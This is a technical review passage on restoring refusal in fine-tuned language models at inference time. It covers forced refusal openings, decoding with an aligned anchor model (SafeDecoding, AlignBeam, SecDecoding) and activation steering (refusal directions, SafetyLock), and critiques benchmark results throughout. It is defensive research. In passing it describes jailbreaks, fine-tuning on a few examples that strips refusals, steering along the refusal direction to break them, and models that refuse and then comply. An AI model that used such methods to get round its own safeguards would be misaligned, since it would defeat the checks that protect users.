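| Test set | No defence | Safety prompt | Forced opening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench, standard (167 harmful requests) | 15.0% | 10.2% | 82.0% |
| HarmBench, contextual (62 harmful) | 8.1% | 8.1% | 85.5% |
| AdvBench (520 harmful) | 17.5% | 15.6% | 97.7% |
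| Sorry-Bench (440 harmful) | 10.9% | 15.2% | 63.0% |
| OR-Bench-Hard (855 harmless) | 11.0% | 14.7% | 23.7% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless (100 harmless) | 10.0% | 10.0% | 29.0% |

Even for the base model, the simplest reading is that the safety prompt did almost nothing, so "counterproductive" is too strong. The drop from 16.9% to 14.3% was about 18 fewer refusals, but the safety prompt produced about 19 more on Sorry-Bench, and the total across all the harmful requests in the table hardly changed. The model's word choice was also partly random, so differences of this size could be chance.

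### Forcing the first words

The forced opening had a much larger effect on the same model. Chawla and colleagues started each answer with "I cannot comply with that request because" and let the model continue. Measured with the judge models released with the test sets, the harmful response rate fell from 47.5% to 1.0% on AdvBench, from 50.9% to 8.4% on the standard HarmBench requests and from 65.1% to 25.5% on Sorry-Bench.

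The harmful response rate depends on the exact wording of the forced opening. On the never-aligned Llama-2-7B, Qi and colleagues measured a rate of 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot", 5.4% with "I cannot fulfill" and 14.4% with "I apologize" alone. An apology can still lead into a helpful answer, whereas "but I cannot" leaves little room for anything except a refusal.

The drawback is over-refusal, which the table probably understates. The forced opening contains "I cannot", which is on the list of refusal phrases, so a count over whole answers would have given 100% in every row. The figures therefore seem to cover only the text that the model added. If so, the model added a further refusal phrase for 29.0% of harmless JailbreakBench requests, but every answer to a harmless request would still have begun with a refusal. An operator can't put such an opening on all traffic and needs a way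 to choose which requests get one.

These experiments also provide only limited evidence about recovery because they used base models. Base models usually finish a refusal once it has begun, but fine-tuning can change that.

### When a forced opening is enough

An answer either opens with a refusal or doesn't, so the probability of a harmful answer has two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm given refusal opening) × P(refusal opening) + P(harm given no refusal opening) × P(no refusal opening)

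Forcing the model to open with a refusal makes P(refusal opening) equal to 1, so the overall probability of harm becomes P(harm given refusal opening). Fine-tuning can raise this probability without anyone noticing, because a damaged model rarely opens with a refusal on its own.

Suppose that a fine-tuned model opens with a refusal for 5% of harmful requests and gives a harmful answer 90% of the time when it doesn't. These invented figures lead to very different results depending on how well the model finishes its refusals:

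| Harm given a refusal opening | Harm without a defence | Harm with a forced opening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 86% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.50 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 88% | 50% |

The two models score almost the same on an ordinary safety test, at 86% and 88%. A forced opening nearly eliminates harmful answers from the first model, but the second still gives harmful answers to half of the requests. A deployer can tell them apart only by forcing each model to begin with a refusal on harmful requests and reading the rest of each response.

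The calculation assumes, perhaps optimistically, that a forced refusal works as well as one the model starts by itself. A damaged model probably still starts refusals mainly for the most blatant requests, which may also be the ones where it is most likely to continue the refusal. Forcing also applies the opening to requests the model was about to answer.

### Can a damaged model finish a refusal?

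A safety prompt or a forced opening often fails to bring refusal back. Leong and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples each, then forced their answers to begin with a refusal. Even 50 tokens of refusal only about halved the number of unsafe answers. The researchers used Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, to check whether each continuation contained anything unsafe. Adding Llama 2's default safety prompt to the forced refusal helped both versions only a little.

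In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, forcing an opening of only a few words on the never-aligned Llama-2-7B cut the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%, leaving about 3% of them. In the experiment by Leong and colleagues, about half remained. The two studies used different requests and judges, and a classifier that flags any unsafe content is stricter than one that counts only the worst answers. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that ten examples can teach a model to abandon a refusal. Leong and colleagues also wrote the forced text for each request, so a single stock phrase would probably not do better.

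Kazdan and colleagues found in 2025 that forced openings restored refusal in some fine-tuned models, but not in those fine-tuned on openly harmful data or those whose fine-tuning changed what follows a refusal.

Counting refusals by looking for refusal phrases can hide this failure, because an answer that starts with "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that" and then gives the instructions anyway counts as a refusal. Chawla and colleagues saw such answers from a mathematics model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, and note that a judge that reads the whole answer classifies them correctly. Their safety tests also stopped each answer after 150 tokens, so they missed any harmful content that would have appeared later.

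An operator can prevent the fine-tuned model from drifting back into compliance by sending a complete, prewritten refusal and not letting the model continue. But the system must then identify which requests to refuse before the model answers. If it wrongly flags a harmless request, the user gets no help, whereas a model continuing from a forced opening might still have helped.

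## Can a second, aligned model steer the first words of the answer?

A forced opening is the same for every request, so it starts a refusal even when the request is harmless. A second model that still refuses harmful requests can supply an opening that fits the request. This anchor model runs alongside the fine-tuned one, and the software combines their predictions for the next token. The anchor makes words like "Sorry" more likely when the request is harmful, and the two models should mostly agree when it is harmless. In most versions, the fine-tuned model continues alone after a few tokens.

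### Mixing a model with a safer copy of itself

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, used this approach against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. They made a copy of the model and trained it with LoRA on at most 72 refusals, most of them written by the model itself. They then mixed this "expert" with the original model, giving each candidate token x the score

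P(x) = p(x) + α(p′(x) − p(x)),

where p is the original model's probability and p′ the expert's. An α of 1 would simply give the expert's probability. Xu and colleagues used α = 3, which goes well beyond the expert's own preference. They considered only tokens that both models ranked highly, going down the two rankings until they had at least five in common.

SafeDecoding mixed the two models only for the first two tokens of each answer. The expert refused too many harmless requests to be useful by itself. On MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness scored out of 10, it got 3.46, compared with 6.70 for the original Vicuna-7B. Mixing two tokens and then letting Vicuna continue alone gave 6.63, and took much less computation than running both models for the whole answer. Many jailbreaks work by getting the model to start by agreeing, so changing the start can be enough to stop them. Six types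 of jailbreak succeeded 40% to 100% of the time against the original Vicuna, but no more than 9% of the time with SafeDecoding.

The method relies on refusal words remaining among the model's likelier first tokens, even when a compliant word is the most likely. Fine-tuning can make refusal words much less likely. In experiments by Leong and colleagues, training on ten harmful examples cut the odds of "Sorry" by a factor of roughly 30,000. The method was also much less effective when Xu and colleagues tested it on Dolphin, an "uncensored" version of Llama 2. The attack success rate on plain harmful requests from AdvBench fell only from 90% to 66%, and one jailbreak still worked every time.

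### Why the two models usually need the same vocabulary

Model families number their tokens differently. Token 500 might be "I" in one model and a comma in another, so adding the two models' probabilities by token number would produce nonsense. SafeDecoding avoids this problem because its expert is a copy of the original model. A company serving many fine-tuned versions would therefore have to train an expert for each.

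Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, reused one pair of small models instead. One member of the pair has had chat training, including safety training, and the other has not. At every token of the answer, proxy tuning adds the difference between their logits to the large model's logits:

logits = large model + small tuned model − small untuned model.

Proxy tuning multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the ratio of the small chat-tuned model's probability to the small untuned model's, then rescales the results to sum to one. If chat training made "Sorry" six times as likely in the small model, proxy tuning multiplies its probability in the large model by six before rescaling. Dividing by the untuned model's probability cancels much of the knowledge and error that the two small models share, so the large model keeps more of its own knowledge.

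Using a pair of 7-billion-parameter models, Liu and colleagues cut the share of toxic continuations from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model from 67.4% to 0% on ToxiGen, a test that gives models hateful statements to continue. They were adding chat behaviour to a base model, not repairing one that fine-tuning had damaged. A deployer could replace the large model with a fine-tuned one, but all three models must share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte of text, a unit all the models share.

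### How AlignBeam translates between models

AlignBeam, which Chawla and colleagues presented in June 2026, lets the anchor come from a different model family than the target model, which is the model being protected. In most of their experiments, the anchor was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, with a two-line safety prompt.

For each mixed token, the software takes the anchor's 50 most likely tokens, converts each one to text and looks for that text in the target model's vocabulary. If the text is a single token there, the token's score is

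α × anchor's probability + (1 − α) × target model's probability.

The software then rescales the scores to add up to 1. This is SafeDecoding's formula rearranged, but α stays between 0 and 1, so the result is a weighted average. The target model can't output a token outside the anchor's top 50, even when α is zero.

Suppose that a fine-tuned model is about to comply with a harmful request and the anchor would refuse. With these invented probabilities, the winner depends on α:

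| First token | Anchor | Fine-tuned model | Mixed score, α = 0.5 | Mixed score, α = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I" | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.325 | 0.38 |
| "Sure" | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

"Sure" has the higher score when α is 0.5 and "I" when it is 0.6, with the switch at about 0.57. SafeDecoding's α of 3 would favor "I" much more strongly, giving it a score of 1.70 and "Sure" a score of −1.10. The word "I" isn't yet a refusal, since "I can help" also starts that way, so the software has to keep mixing the two models' predictions for a few more tokens.

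Some anchor tokens have no single equivalent in the target model's vocabulary, which might split " cannot" into " can" and "not". This happens for about 12% of anchor tokens when the models come from different families. AlignBeam normally drops such tokens, but a variant keeps the first piece. On a mathematics model, the variant raised the refusal rate on AdvBench from 80.6% to 93.8%, even though a first piece such as " can" could lead to either refusal or help. This may be because dropping tokens had removed some of the anchor's usual ways of refusing.

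AlignBeam builds an answer in three phases:

1. It takes the three highest-scoring mixed tokens and starts a separate answer, or beam, with each.
2. It extends each beam with the highest-scoring mixed token until the beam has reached a set length, normally six tokens.
3. The target model finishes each beam alone. A judge, which is the same Qwen model as the anchor, rates the three answers for harm from 1 to 5, and the software returns the one with the lowest rating.

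In the example above, "I" would probably start a beam even at α = 0.5, because it scores second of the two tokens shown. The judge could then still pick the refusal when it compares the finished answers. AlignBeam nominally requires a rating of 2.5 or less, but the judge can't block an answer, because AlignBeam returns the least harmful beam if none qualifies.

A stopping rule also limits how many tokens the target model may add (20 more than the mixed length) if a beam's mixed tokens already contain a standard refusal phrase. Chawla and colleagues introduced this rule because base models tend to ramble after a refusal. It also leaves less room for a model to comply after refusing, so the results don't come from steering alone.

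### Results on five models

The table shows refusal rates without and with AlignBeam, measured by looking for refusal phrases in the responses. The HarmBench column covers that benchmark's standard requests. AdvBench and HarmBench mostly contain direct requests, while WildJailbreak disguises its requests in longer prompts.

| Target model | AdvBench | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
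| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 17.5% → 94.4% | 15.0% → 79.6% | 13.3% → 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 91.9% → 95.8% | 61.7% → 80.8% | 16.1% → 20.9% |
| MedLlama-3-8B (medicine) | 40.2% → 91.7% | 16.8% → 78.4% | 14.1% → 16.2% |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 29.6% → 94.8% | 23.4% → 79.6% | 42.7% → 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 11.2% → 80.6% | 12.6% → 63.5% | 11.5% → 15.0% |
| Average | 38.1% → 91.5% | 25.9% → 76.4% | 19.5% → 21.0% |

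The method therefore works well on direct requests and hardly at all on disguised ones. Chawla and colleagues attribute the poor result on disguised requests to the short mixed opening, saying that these prompts lead to harm later in the answer. A weak anchor may be the larger problem. When they added AlignBeam to the already aligned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of WildJailbreak answers that a judge model rated safe fell from 62.2% to 52.0%. A short opening could explain why safety didn't improve, but the decline makes more sense if the 3-billion-parameter anchor often fails to detect a disguised request and pulls the larger model towards answering it.

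Steering also did no better on direct requests than the fixed opening sentence from the previous section. On the Llama base model, the fixed sentence produced slightly more refusals than AlignBeam on both AdvBench and HarmBench. An anchor may have the advantage of leaving harmless requests alone, although AlignBeam still raised over-refusal.

AlignBeam did compare well with the earlier mixing methods. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base with an aligned 7-billion-parameter anchor, judges rated 98.2% of its HarmBench answers safe, compared with 88.6% for proxy tuning and 87.4% for SafeDecoding. The gap was wider with a 0.5-billion-parameter anchor, at 80.2% for AlignBeam, 62.3% for proxy tuning and 59.3% for SafeDecoding.

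### How many tokens, and how much weight?

Chawla and colleagues varied the number of mixed tokens on the Llama base model, with α at 0.85. Each row gives refusal rates from the same set of runs, so the HarmBench starting point differs slightly from the one above.

| Mixed steps | AdvBench | HarmBench | Sorry-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 17.5% | 13.8% | 10.9% |
| 0 (three beams and a judge) | 30.4% | 17.4% | 18.6% |
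| 3 | 92.7% | 77.8% | 60.0% |
| 6 | 93.5% | 80.8% | 61.6% |
| 20 | 97.3% | 79.6% | 68.2% |

Mixing in the aligned model for just the first three tokens gave nearly all the benefit on AdvBench and HarmBench. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that even models that were never aligned usually finish a refusal once it has begun. Three tokens may not be enough for a model that fine-tuning has taught to abandon refusals partway through.

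Increasing the anchor's weight, α, raised refusal only up to a point. With six mixed steps, refusal on AdvBench was 41.2% at α = 0.10, 81.0% at 0.25, 94.4% at 0.50 and 93.5% at 0.75. Once the anchor's most likely token is chosen at each of the first few steps, extra weight can't change much.

### How much of the effect comes from the anchor's safety training?

To measure the effect of the anchor's safety training, Chawla and colleagues replaced the anchor with the base version of the same Qwen model, which has had no chat or safety training. Refusal fell from 94.4% to 69.4% on AdvBench and from 79.6% to 52.1% on HarmBench, so safety training in the anchor added about 25 points. But even the unaligned anchor raised refusal substantially, because the Llama model without any defence refused only 17.5% of AdvBench requests and 15.0% of HarmBench requests.

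They attribute the remaining improvement to beam search, the use of several candidate answers. Two of their other results make this unlikely. Three beams and a judge, without mixed steps, raised refusal on AdvBench only to 30.4%. When they kept the mixing but removed the judge, refusal rose slightly, to 97.9%. A better explanation may be that the "unaligned" anchor already had a strong tendency to refuse. Qwen3-8B-Base, a later base model from the same family, refused 91.9% of AdvBench requests with no defence. The anchor's safety prompt may have helped too.

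The choice of anchor also affected how well the system distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Base refused 94.6% of HarmBench requests with a 7-billion-parameter anchor and 70.7% with a 0.5-billion-parameter one. With the smaller anchor, it nevertheless refused more harmless requests on OR-Bench-Hard (62.8%, compared with 41.1%). Chawla and colleagues conclude that an anchor's calibration matters more than its size, but their experiment can't separate the two because the better-calibrated anchor was also larger.

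### The model that refused and then complied

With six mixed tokens, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct followed the anchor's refusal with the harmful answer, so Chawla and colleagues increased the number to 20. This made the problem much less common but didn't eliminate it, and the model still had the lowest refusal rates of the five models on AdvBench and HarmBench. Xu and colleagues had seen the same failure in rare cases with SafeDecoding.

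Mixing for longer helps because the anchor keeps influencing the text after the refusal has begun. Once mixing stops, the target model generates the rest alone, as it does after a forced opening. A deployer should therefore choose the number of mixed tokens by testing how well the fine-tuned model finishes refusals. The number that worked for a Llama base model may be too low for that model.

### Had these models lost any refusal?

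The origins of the specialist medical, financial and mathematics models suggest that fine-tuning did not erode their safety, contrary to Chawla and colleagues' description. *Instruction Pre-Training* (Cheng, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes making the financial model by continuing to pretrain the base version of Llama 3 8B, not Meta's chat version. The model card for the medical model, John Snow Labs' *JSL-MedLlama-3-8B-v2.0*, lists the same base model as its starting point. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes training the mathematics model on 776,000 mathematics instruction examples, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this model never learned to refuse.

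The other two models are base models, so there is no sign that any of the five was ever an aligned chat model. The refusal rates fit this, since the medical and financial models without a defence refused more AdvBench requests than the Llama 3.1 base model did. The comparison is inexact because the medical and financial models came from the earlier Llama 3, but it gives no reason to think that their specialist training removed much refusal.

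The main experiments therefore show that an anchor can add refusals to models that rarely refused on their own. Restoring lost refusals could be easier, because a fine-tuned chat model may retain some of its safety training and need little steering. It could also be harder, because harmful fine-tuning can make a model very confident in a compliant opening and less likely to finish a refusal, problems that an ordinary base model doesn't have.

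Only one of their experiments fine-tuned an aligned model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on customer-service data about wealth management. This did little damage to the model's safety, so there was little to recover. The table gives the share of answers that judge models considered safe.

| Test set | Original chat model | After fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, with AlignBeam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
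| AdvBench | 99.8% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| HarmBench, standard | 95.2% | 95.2% | 98.2% |
| HarmBench, contextual | 98.4% | 90.3% | 100.0% |
| Sorry-Bench | 83.6% | 75.7% | 85.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 62.2% | 81.4% | 62.9% |

AlignBeam reversed the decline on Sorry-Bench and on the contextual HarmBench requests, though the HarmBench change amounts to six answers out of 62. On WildJailbreak, the fine-tuned model did better than the original, but AlignBeam removed the whole improvement. An anchor can thus make a model less safe on requests the model handles better than the anchor. A deployer would need to compare the two models on disguised requests before mixing them.

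### Small guides for models with their refusals removed

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested recovery more directly in *SecDecoding*. Two of their target models were versions of Llama 3 that they describe as fine-tuned to remove the safety training. They also tested an ordinary Qwen2-7B and an unaligned version of Qwen2-72B.

Like proxy tuning, SecDecoding adds the logit difference between two small models, in this case a model of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a copy trained to refuse harmful requests. But it adjusts the weight on this difference at each token t:

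αₜ = 10 × (1 − exp(−10dₜ)) × exp(−0.05(t − 1)).

dₜ measures how much the two small models differ on a list of refusal words. When they don't differ, dₜ is zero and they have no effect on the large model's output. At the first token, a dₜ of 0.5 gives a weight of about 9.9, and a dₜ of 0.001 gives about 0.1. The last factor makes the weight fade slowly. If dₜ stayed the same, the weight at the 21st token would still be 37% of its starting value. SecDecoding can therefore keep supporting a refusal well after SafeDecoding would have stopped.

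Wang and colleagues used seven kinds of jailbreak on harmful requests. These are the average attack success rates:

| Target model | No defence | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, refusals removed | 63% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama 3 70B, refusals removed | 90% | 71% | 12% |
| Qwen2-7B | 68% | 13% | 1% |
| Qwen2-72B, unaligned version | 88% | 79% | 8% |

This is the best evidence here that a small guide model can restore refusals that someone has removed. But it has a serious gap, because the team counted refusals by searching for refusal phrases, so an answer that refused and then complied would still count as a refusal. The defence also lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 51.9% to 43.2%.

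The guide's abilities limit how well this approach works. Wang and colleagues note that if the small models fail to detect a subtle harmful request, their outputs won't differ enough to steer the large one. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, an attack that hides the request inside another task still succeeded 26% of the time. AlignBeam had similar trouble with WildJailbreak.

They also used a Llama guide with Qwen target models, converting each of the guide's tokens to text and dividing its probability among the matching Qwen tokens. The seven attacks succeeded 0% to 9% of the time on Qwen2-7B and 0% to 14% of the time on the 72-billion-parameter model. This translation method came several months before the work of Chawla and colleagues, although they write that existing mixing defences need a shared vocabulary. Wang and colleagues found that when models prefer different refusal words, mixing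 them can occasionally lower the probability of both refusals enough for a compliant word to be chosen.

SecDecoding might also work for customers of a hosted model, if the company's API returns the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Wang and colleagues report near-perfect results on GPT-3.5 using only its top five tokens. Those results should be replicated, because four of the five rows in their GPT-3.5 table, including the one without a defence, are identical to their figures for Qwen2-7B.

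### When the guide is unreliable

*To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) found that a guide which helps one model can harm another. The researchers first tested an existing method, Nudging, which uses the guide's token whenever the target model's top token has a probability below 0.4. Across nine models and six tests of reasoning, truthfulness and safety, some pairs did better than the target model alone and others did worse. On GSM8K's school maths problems, for example, the base model Gemma-2-9B solved 59% with a small Llama guide and 50% with a small Qwen guide.

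Pairs in which the guide stepped in more often tended to perform worse, and the correlation was statistically significant on three of the six tests. Gan and colleagues suggest that a bad token from the guide leaves the target model in an unfamiliar position, so it becomes uncertain again and the guide steps in with more bad tokens. The overlap between the two models' likely tokens didn't predict which pairs would work, but a deployer can measure how often the guide steps in on a small sample of prompts and treat a high rate as a warning.

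BlendIn takes a weighted average of the two models' probabilities when the target model is uncertain. The weight of the guide (the aligned model) is roughly its top probability divided by the sum of both models' top probabilities, plus a small bonus if the guide's token is also plausible under the target model. If the guide's top token has a probability of 0.9 and the target model's has 0.3, the guide's weight is about 0.75. If both probabilities are 0.3, the weight is about 0.5.

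The benefit was small. Gan and colleagues report improvements of up to 50%, but the largest was one pair of models rising from 10% to 15% on 100 prompts from XSTest, a safety test. On the full test, the same pair scored 90% with either method. The gap between 10% and 90% is far too large to be sampling error, so the XSTest figures are hard to trust. No pair improved by more than two points on any full test, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

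Another weakness of BlendIn and Nudging, which matters particularly for fine-tuned models, is that they use the guide only when the target model is uncertain. In the worked example, the fine-tuned model gave "Sure" a probability of 0.7, well above the threshold of 0.4, so it would have started to comply without any input from the guide. SecDecoding avoids this by basing its decision on the disagreement between two small models, which doesn't depend on how confident the damaged model is.

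## Can adding a direction to the model's activations restore refusal?

Activation addition, also known as steering, acts earlier in the computation than mixing two models, which changes the probabilities at the end. While the model runs, the software adds a vector to the activations at one or more layers, and the remaining layers compute the next token from the altered values. If the vector points from the activations for requests the model answers towards those for requests it refuses, refusal becomes more likely. This method needs no second model at run time, but it does need access to the activations, which customers of a hosted service don't have.

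### Finding a refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction in activation space controls much of the refusal in aligned chat models. To find it, researchers run a model on harmful and harmless prompts, record the activations at one layer and one token, and subtract the averages:

r = average activation for harmful prompts − average activation for harmless prompts.

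Activation addition then replaces each activation vector h with

h′ = h + αr,

where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model towards compliance, and much of the research has used the direction this way, to break refusals.

Every layer and token position gives a different candidate for r, so researchers choose among them by experiment. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows a procedure in which a good candidate stops the model refusing harmful prompts when it is removed from the activations, and makes the model refuse harmless prompts when it is added. The selection test therefore already shows that adding the chosen direction can cause over-refusal.

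An example with two numbers per activation shows why. Suppose that in the aligned model the average is (5, 4) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones, so r = (4, 3). Suppose also that the later layers produce a refusal whenever the two numbers add up to more than 7. After fine-tuning, the model answers all three of these requests:

| Request | No push | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
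| How to rob a bank | (3, 2) answers | (4.2, 2.9) refuses | (5, 3.5) refuses | (7, 5) refuses |
| How to kill a frozen process | (2, 2) answers | (3.2, 2.9) answers | (4, 3.5) refuses | (6, 5) refuses |
| How to make soup | (0, 1) answers | (1.2, 1.9) answers | (2, 2.5) answers | (4, 4) refuses |

A push of α = 0.3 repairs the model. At 0.5 the model also refuses the question about the frozen process, and at 1 it refuses everything. The push raises every sum by 7α, which has the same effect as lowering the refusal threshold from 7 to 7 − 7α, so it can't widen the gap between the robbery and the frozen process. The later layers of a real model do more than add two numbers, so the equivalence is only approximate, but the push still moves harmless requests along with harmful ones.

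### How much can a constant push repair?

Harmless fine-tuning shifts the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones at the last template token. Adding a direction could push them back, but Cao and colleagues found that the shift is uneven. In the fine-tuned models that refused less, the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 53% of its original size, and the spread of the scores grew by about 30% because some harmful requests moved much further than others. Adding enough of the direction to bring those requests back leaves a smaller margin before the model treats harmless requests as harmful too.

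Chhabra and colleagues measured false refusals on five public fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B, specialised in medicine, law or finance. They gave each model 1,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Plain activation addition raised the false refusal rate by 89 to 99 percentage points, with an average of 94.0. Adding the direction with less strength would have caused fewer refusals, so these figures depend on the settings used. Still, we would expect a model to refuse nearly everything based on the α = 1 column of the example.

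One direction may not be enough to restore refusal. In one of Lee and colleagues' damaged models, adding back only the strongest direction restored nearly as much refusal as copying the full activations, but in another it restored far less.

### Pushing only when the request looks harmful

*InferAligner*, a method from 2024, addresses over-refusal with a gate:

h′ = h + gαr,

where g is 1 if the activations for the request look harmful and 0 otherwise. The direction r comes from a separate aligned model, and the gate reads the activations of the model that needs protection. This division makes sense for a fine-tuned model, which may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after losing the habit of refusing. The aligned model supplies the push that the fine-tuned one no longer produces. For the vector to mean anything in the second model, the two need activations of the same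 size and a similar internal layout, which models descended from a common ancestor usually have.

A gated method depends on its detector. A harmless request that triggers the gate is steered toward refusal at full strength, and a harmful request that doesn't trigger it isn't steered at all. Chhabra and colleagues also tested a gated method, conditional activation steering, on their five models, and false refusals still rose by 61.9 points on average. This is hard to reconcile with Cao and colleagues' experiments, in which no harmless request crossed the aligned model's original threshold in any of 138 fine-tuned versions. The two detectors work differently, however. A gate that opens for most Alpaca instructions probably has a badly chosen threshold, so the result is better evidence that gates are easy to set wrongly than that they can't work.

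### SafetyLock: small pushes at selected attention heads

Most of the direct evidence on fine-tuned models comes from *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which presents SafetyLock, a method designed to restore refusal in these models. SafetyLock adds small vectors to a few attention heads instead of adding one vector to a whole layer. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, with 32 in each of its 32 layers.

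Zhu and colleagues prepare the vectors once, using the aligned base model:

1. They run the model on questions that each have a safe and an unsafe answer, and record the output of every head. One question asks the model to agree that a celebrity is an idiot. The safe answer declines to give an opinion, and the unsafe one agrees.
2. For each head, they train a logistic-regression probe to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, using 60% of the data, and measure its accuracy on the other 40%.
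3. They keep the heads with the most accurate probes, 24 in Llama-3-8B and 48 in the 70-billion-parameter version.
4. For each of these heads, they average its output over the last few tokens of the safe answers and subtract the same average for the unsafe answers. This gives the head's direction, θ.

The method adds ασθ to the output of each chosen head for every token the fine-tuned model generates. σ measures how much the head's activations normally vary along each coordinate of θ, so the amount added is proportional to the head's usual range. Zhu and colleagues compute σ after multiplying the activations by θ, so θ counts twice. If two coordinates vary equally but one has twice the safe-unsafe difference, the method adds four times as much to that one.

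SafetyLock has no gate, so it shifts the model's activations on harmless requests too. The model still answered 98.1% of 500 harmless Alpaca instructions, compared with 99.4% without SafetyLock. One reason may be that θ comes from comparing answers, whereas an ordinary refusal direction comes from comparing requests. A soup recipe is already a safe answer, so shifting the activations further in the safe direction needn't turn it into a refusal. It probably also helps that SafetyLock changes only a small number of attention heads.

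Strengthening the intervention reduces harmful answers only up to a point. Harmful answers from both Llama models fell sharply as α rose from 0 to 4, then slowly became more common again. Zhu and colleagues recommend a value of about 4 to 6. Increasing the number of heads had a similar effect. On the 8-billion-parameter model, six heads cut the harmful response rate from 70% to around 15%, and 24 did better still, but with 96 some measures got slightly worse. Zhu and colleagues suggest that too strong an intervention disrupts what the model has learned about safety.

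### Results by kind of fine-tune

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned three aligned models on each of three kinds of data. The harmful data were the rejected answers in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. The new-identity data were the ten examples from Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiments, and the harmless data were 50,000 Alpaca examples. The HEx-PHI column covers the 330 requests that Qi and colleagues used and counts only answers that received the worst score on a five-point scale. The AdvBench column counts answers without a standard refusal phrase.

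| Model | Training data | HEx-PHI | AdvBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | Harmful | 70.0% → 3.3% | 49.2% → 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | New identity | 53.3% → 1.2% | 38.5% → 5.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | Harmless | 54.2% → 0.03% | 42.9% → 0.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | Harmful | 45.8% → 3.6% | 44.8% → 3.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | New identity | 15.6% → 5.6% | 9.4% → 1.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | Harmless | 30.6% → 5.2% | 20.8% → 1.2% |
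| Mistral-Large-2 (123B) | Harmful | 85.5% → 1.5% | 80.8% → 16.9% |
| Mistral-Large-2 (123B) | New identity | 92.1% → 0% | 82.5% → 10.0% |
| Mistral-Large-2 (123B) | Harmless | 49.1% → 5.2% | 19.2% → 1.8% |

The reductions are large for all three kinds of data. SafetyLock worked even after harmful fine-tuning, where a forced opening often fails. This may be because SafetyLock adds its direction at every token, while a forced opening only sets the first few words.

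The weakest results are on Mistral-Large-2. After harmful training, 16.9% of its AdvBench answers still contained no refusal, although only 1.5% of its HEx-PHI answers got the worst score. The two figures differ partly because the second counts only the worst answers. Mistral's average HEx-PHI score was 2.28 out of 5, compared with 1.36 for Llama-3-8B, so many of its answers must have fallen between a clean refusal and the worst category.

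Some of the figures can't be exactly right. One answer out of 330 is 0.3%, so a rate of 0.03% is impossible and probably a misprint. The 70-billion-parameter model's HEx-PHI rates of 15.63% and 5.58% don't correspond to whole numbers of answers either. These errors don't change the overall result.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the amount of harmful data. With 10,000 harmful examples, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 62.3% without SafetyLock and 3.5% with it, so the defence still worked with more data of the same kind. But the fine-tuning in this test wasn't designed to defeat SafetyLock, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that someone with access to the weights or activations could work out how to reverse it.

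SafetyLock can also be built into the model's weights. It adds the same vector for every token and request, so a developer can compute the vector's effect once and store it in the layer's bias, a constant that the layer adds to its output. This version adds no computation at run time, but it edits the weights, so it is no longer inference-time recovery. It also fixes the vector's strength, which the operator of the ordinary version can adjust or set to zero.

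### Why should the aligned model's directions still fit?

Zhu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning changes activations without much affecting the difference between safe and unsafe answers. If it adds the same change Δ to both, then

(safe + Δ) − (unsafe + Δ) = safe − unsafe,

and the old direction is still correct. The argument depends on Δ being the same for both kinds of answer. This is plausible for training on mathematics. It is less obvious for training on unsafe answers, which might affect the activations for those answers in particular.

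Their evidence for the assumption is weak. They compared safety directions in the original and fine-tuned models for the head with the most accurate probe, in the 31st of 32 layers, and found almost no divergence. Little can be inferred from this about the other 23 heads. Other researchers have found that the refusal direction moves considerably. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025), it drifted during instruction fine-tuning in all three models tested. The drift was fastest early in training and consistently strong in the deeper layers. Tian and colleagues measured an average rotation of 54 degrees after harmful fine-tuning.

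The old direction can still be useful after the refusal direction has rotated, because part of a push along the old direction acts along the new one. A larger α could compensate for the weaker effect. But at 54 degrees, the part of the push perpendicular to the new direction is about 81% of the push's length, and it grows with α too. That part could have no effect, or it could damage the model's other abilities.

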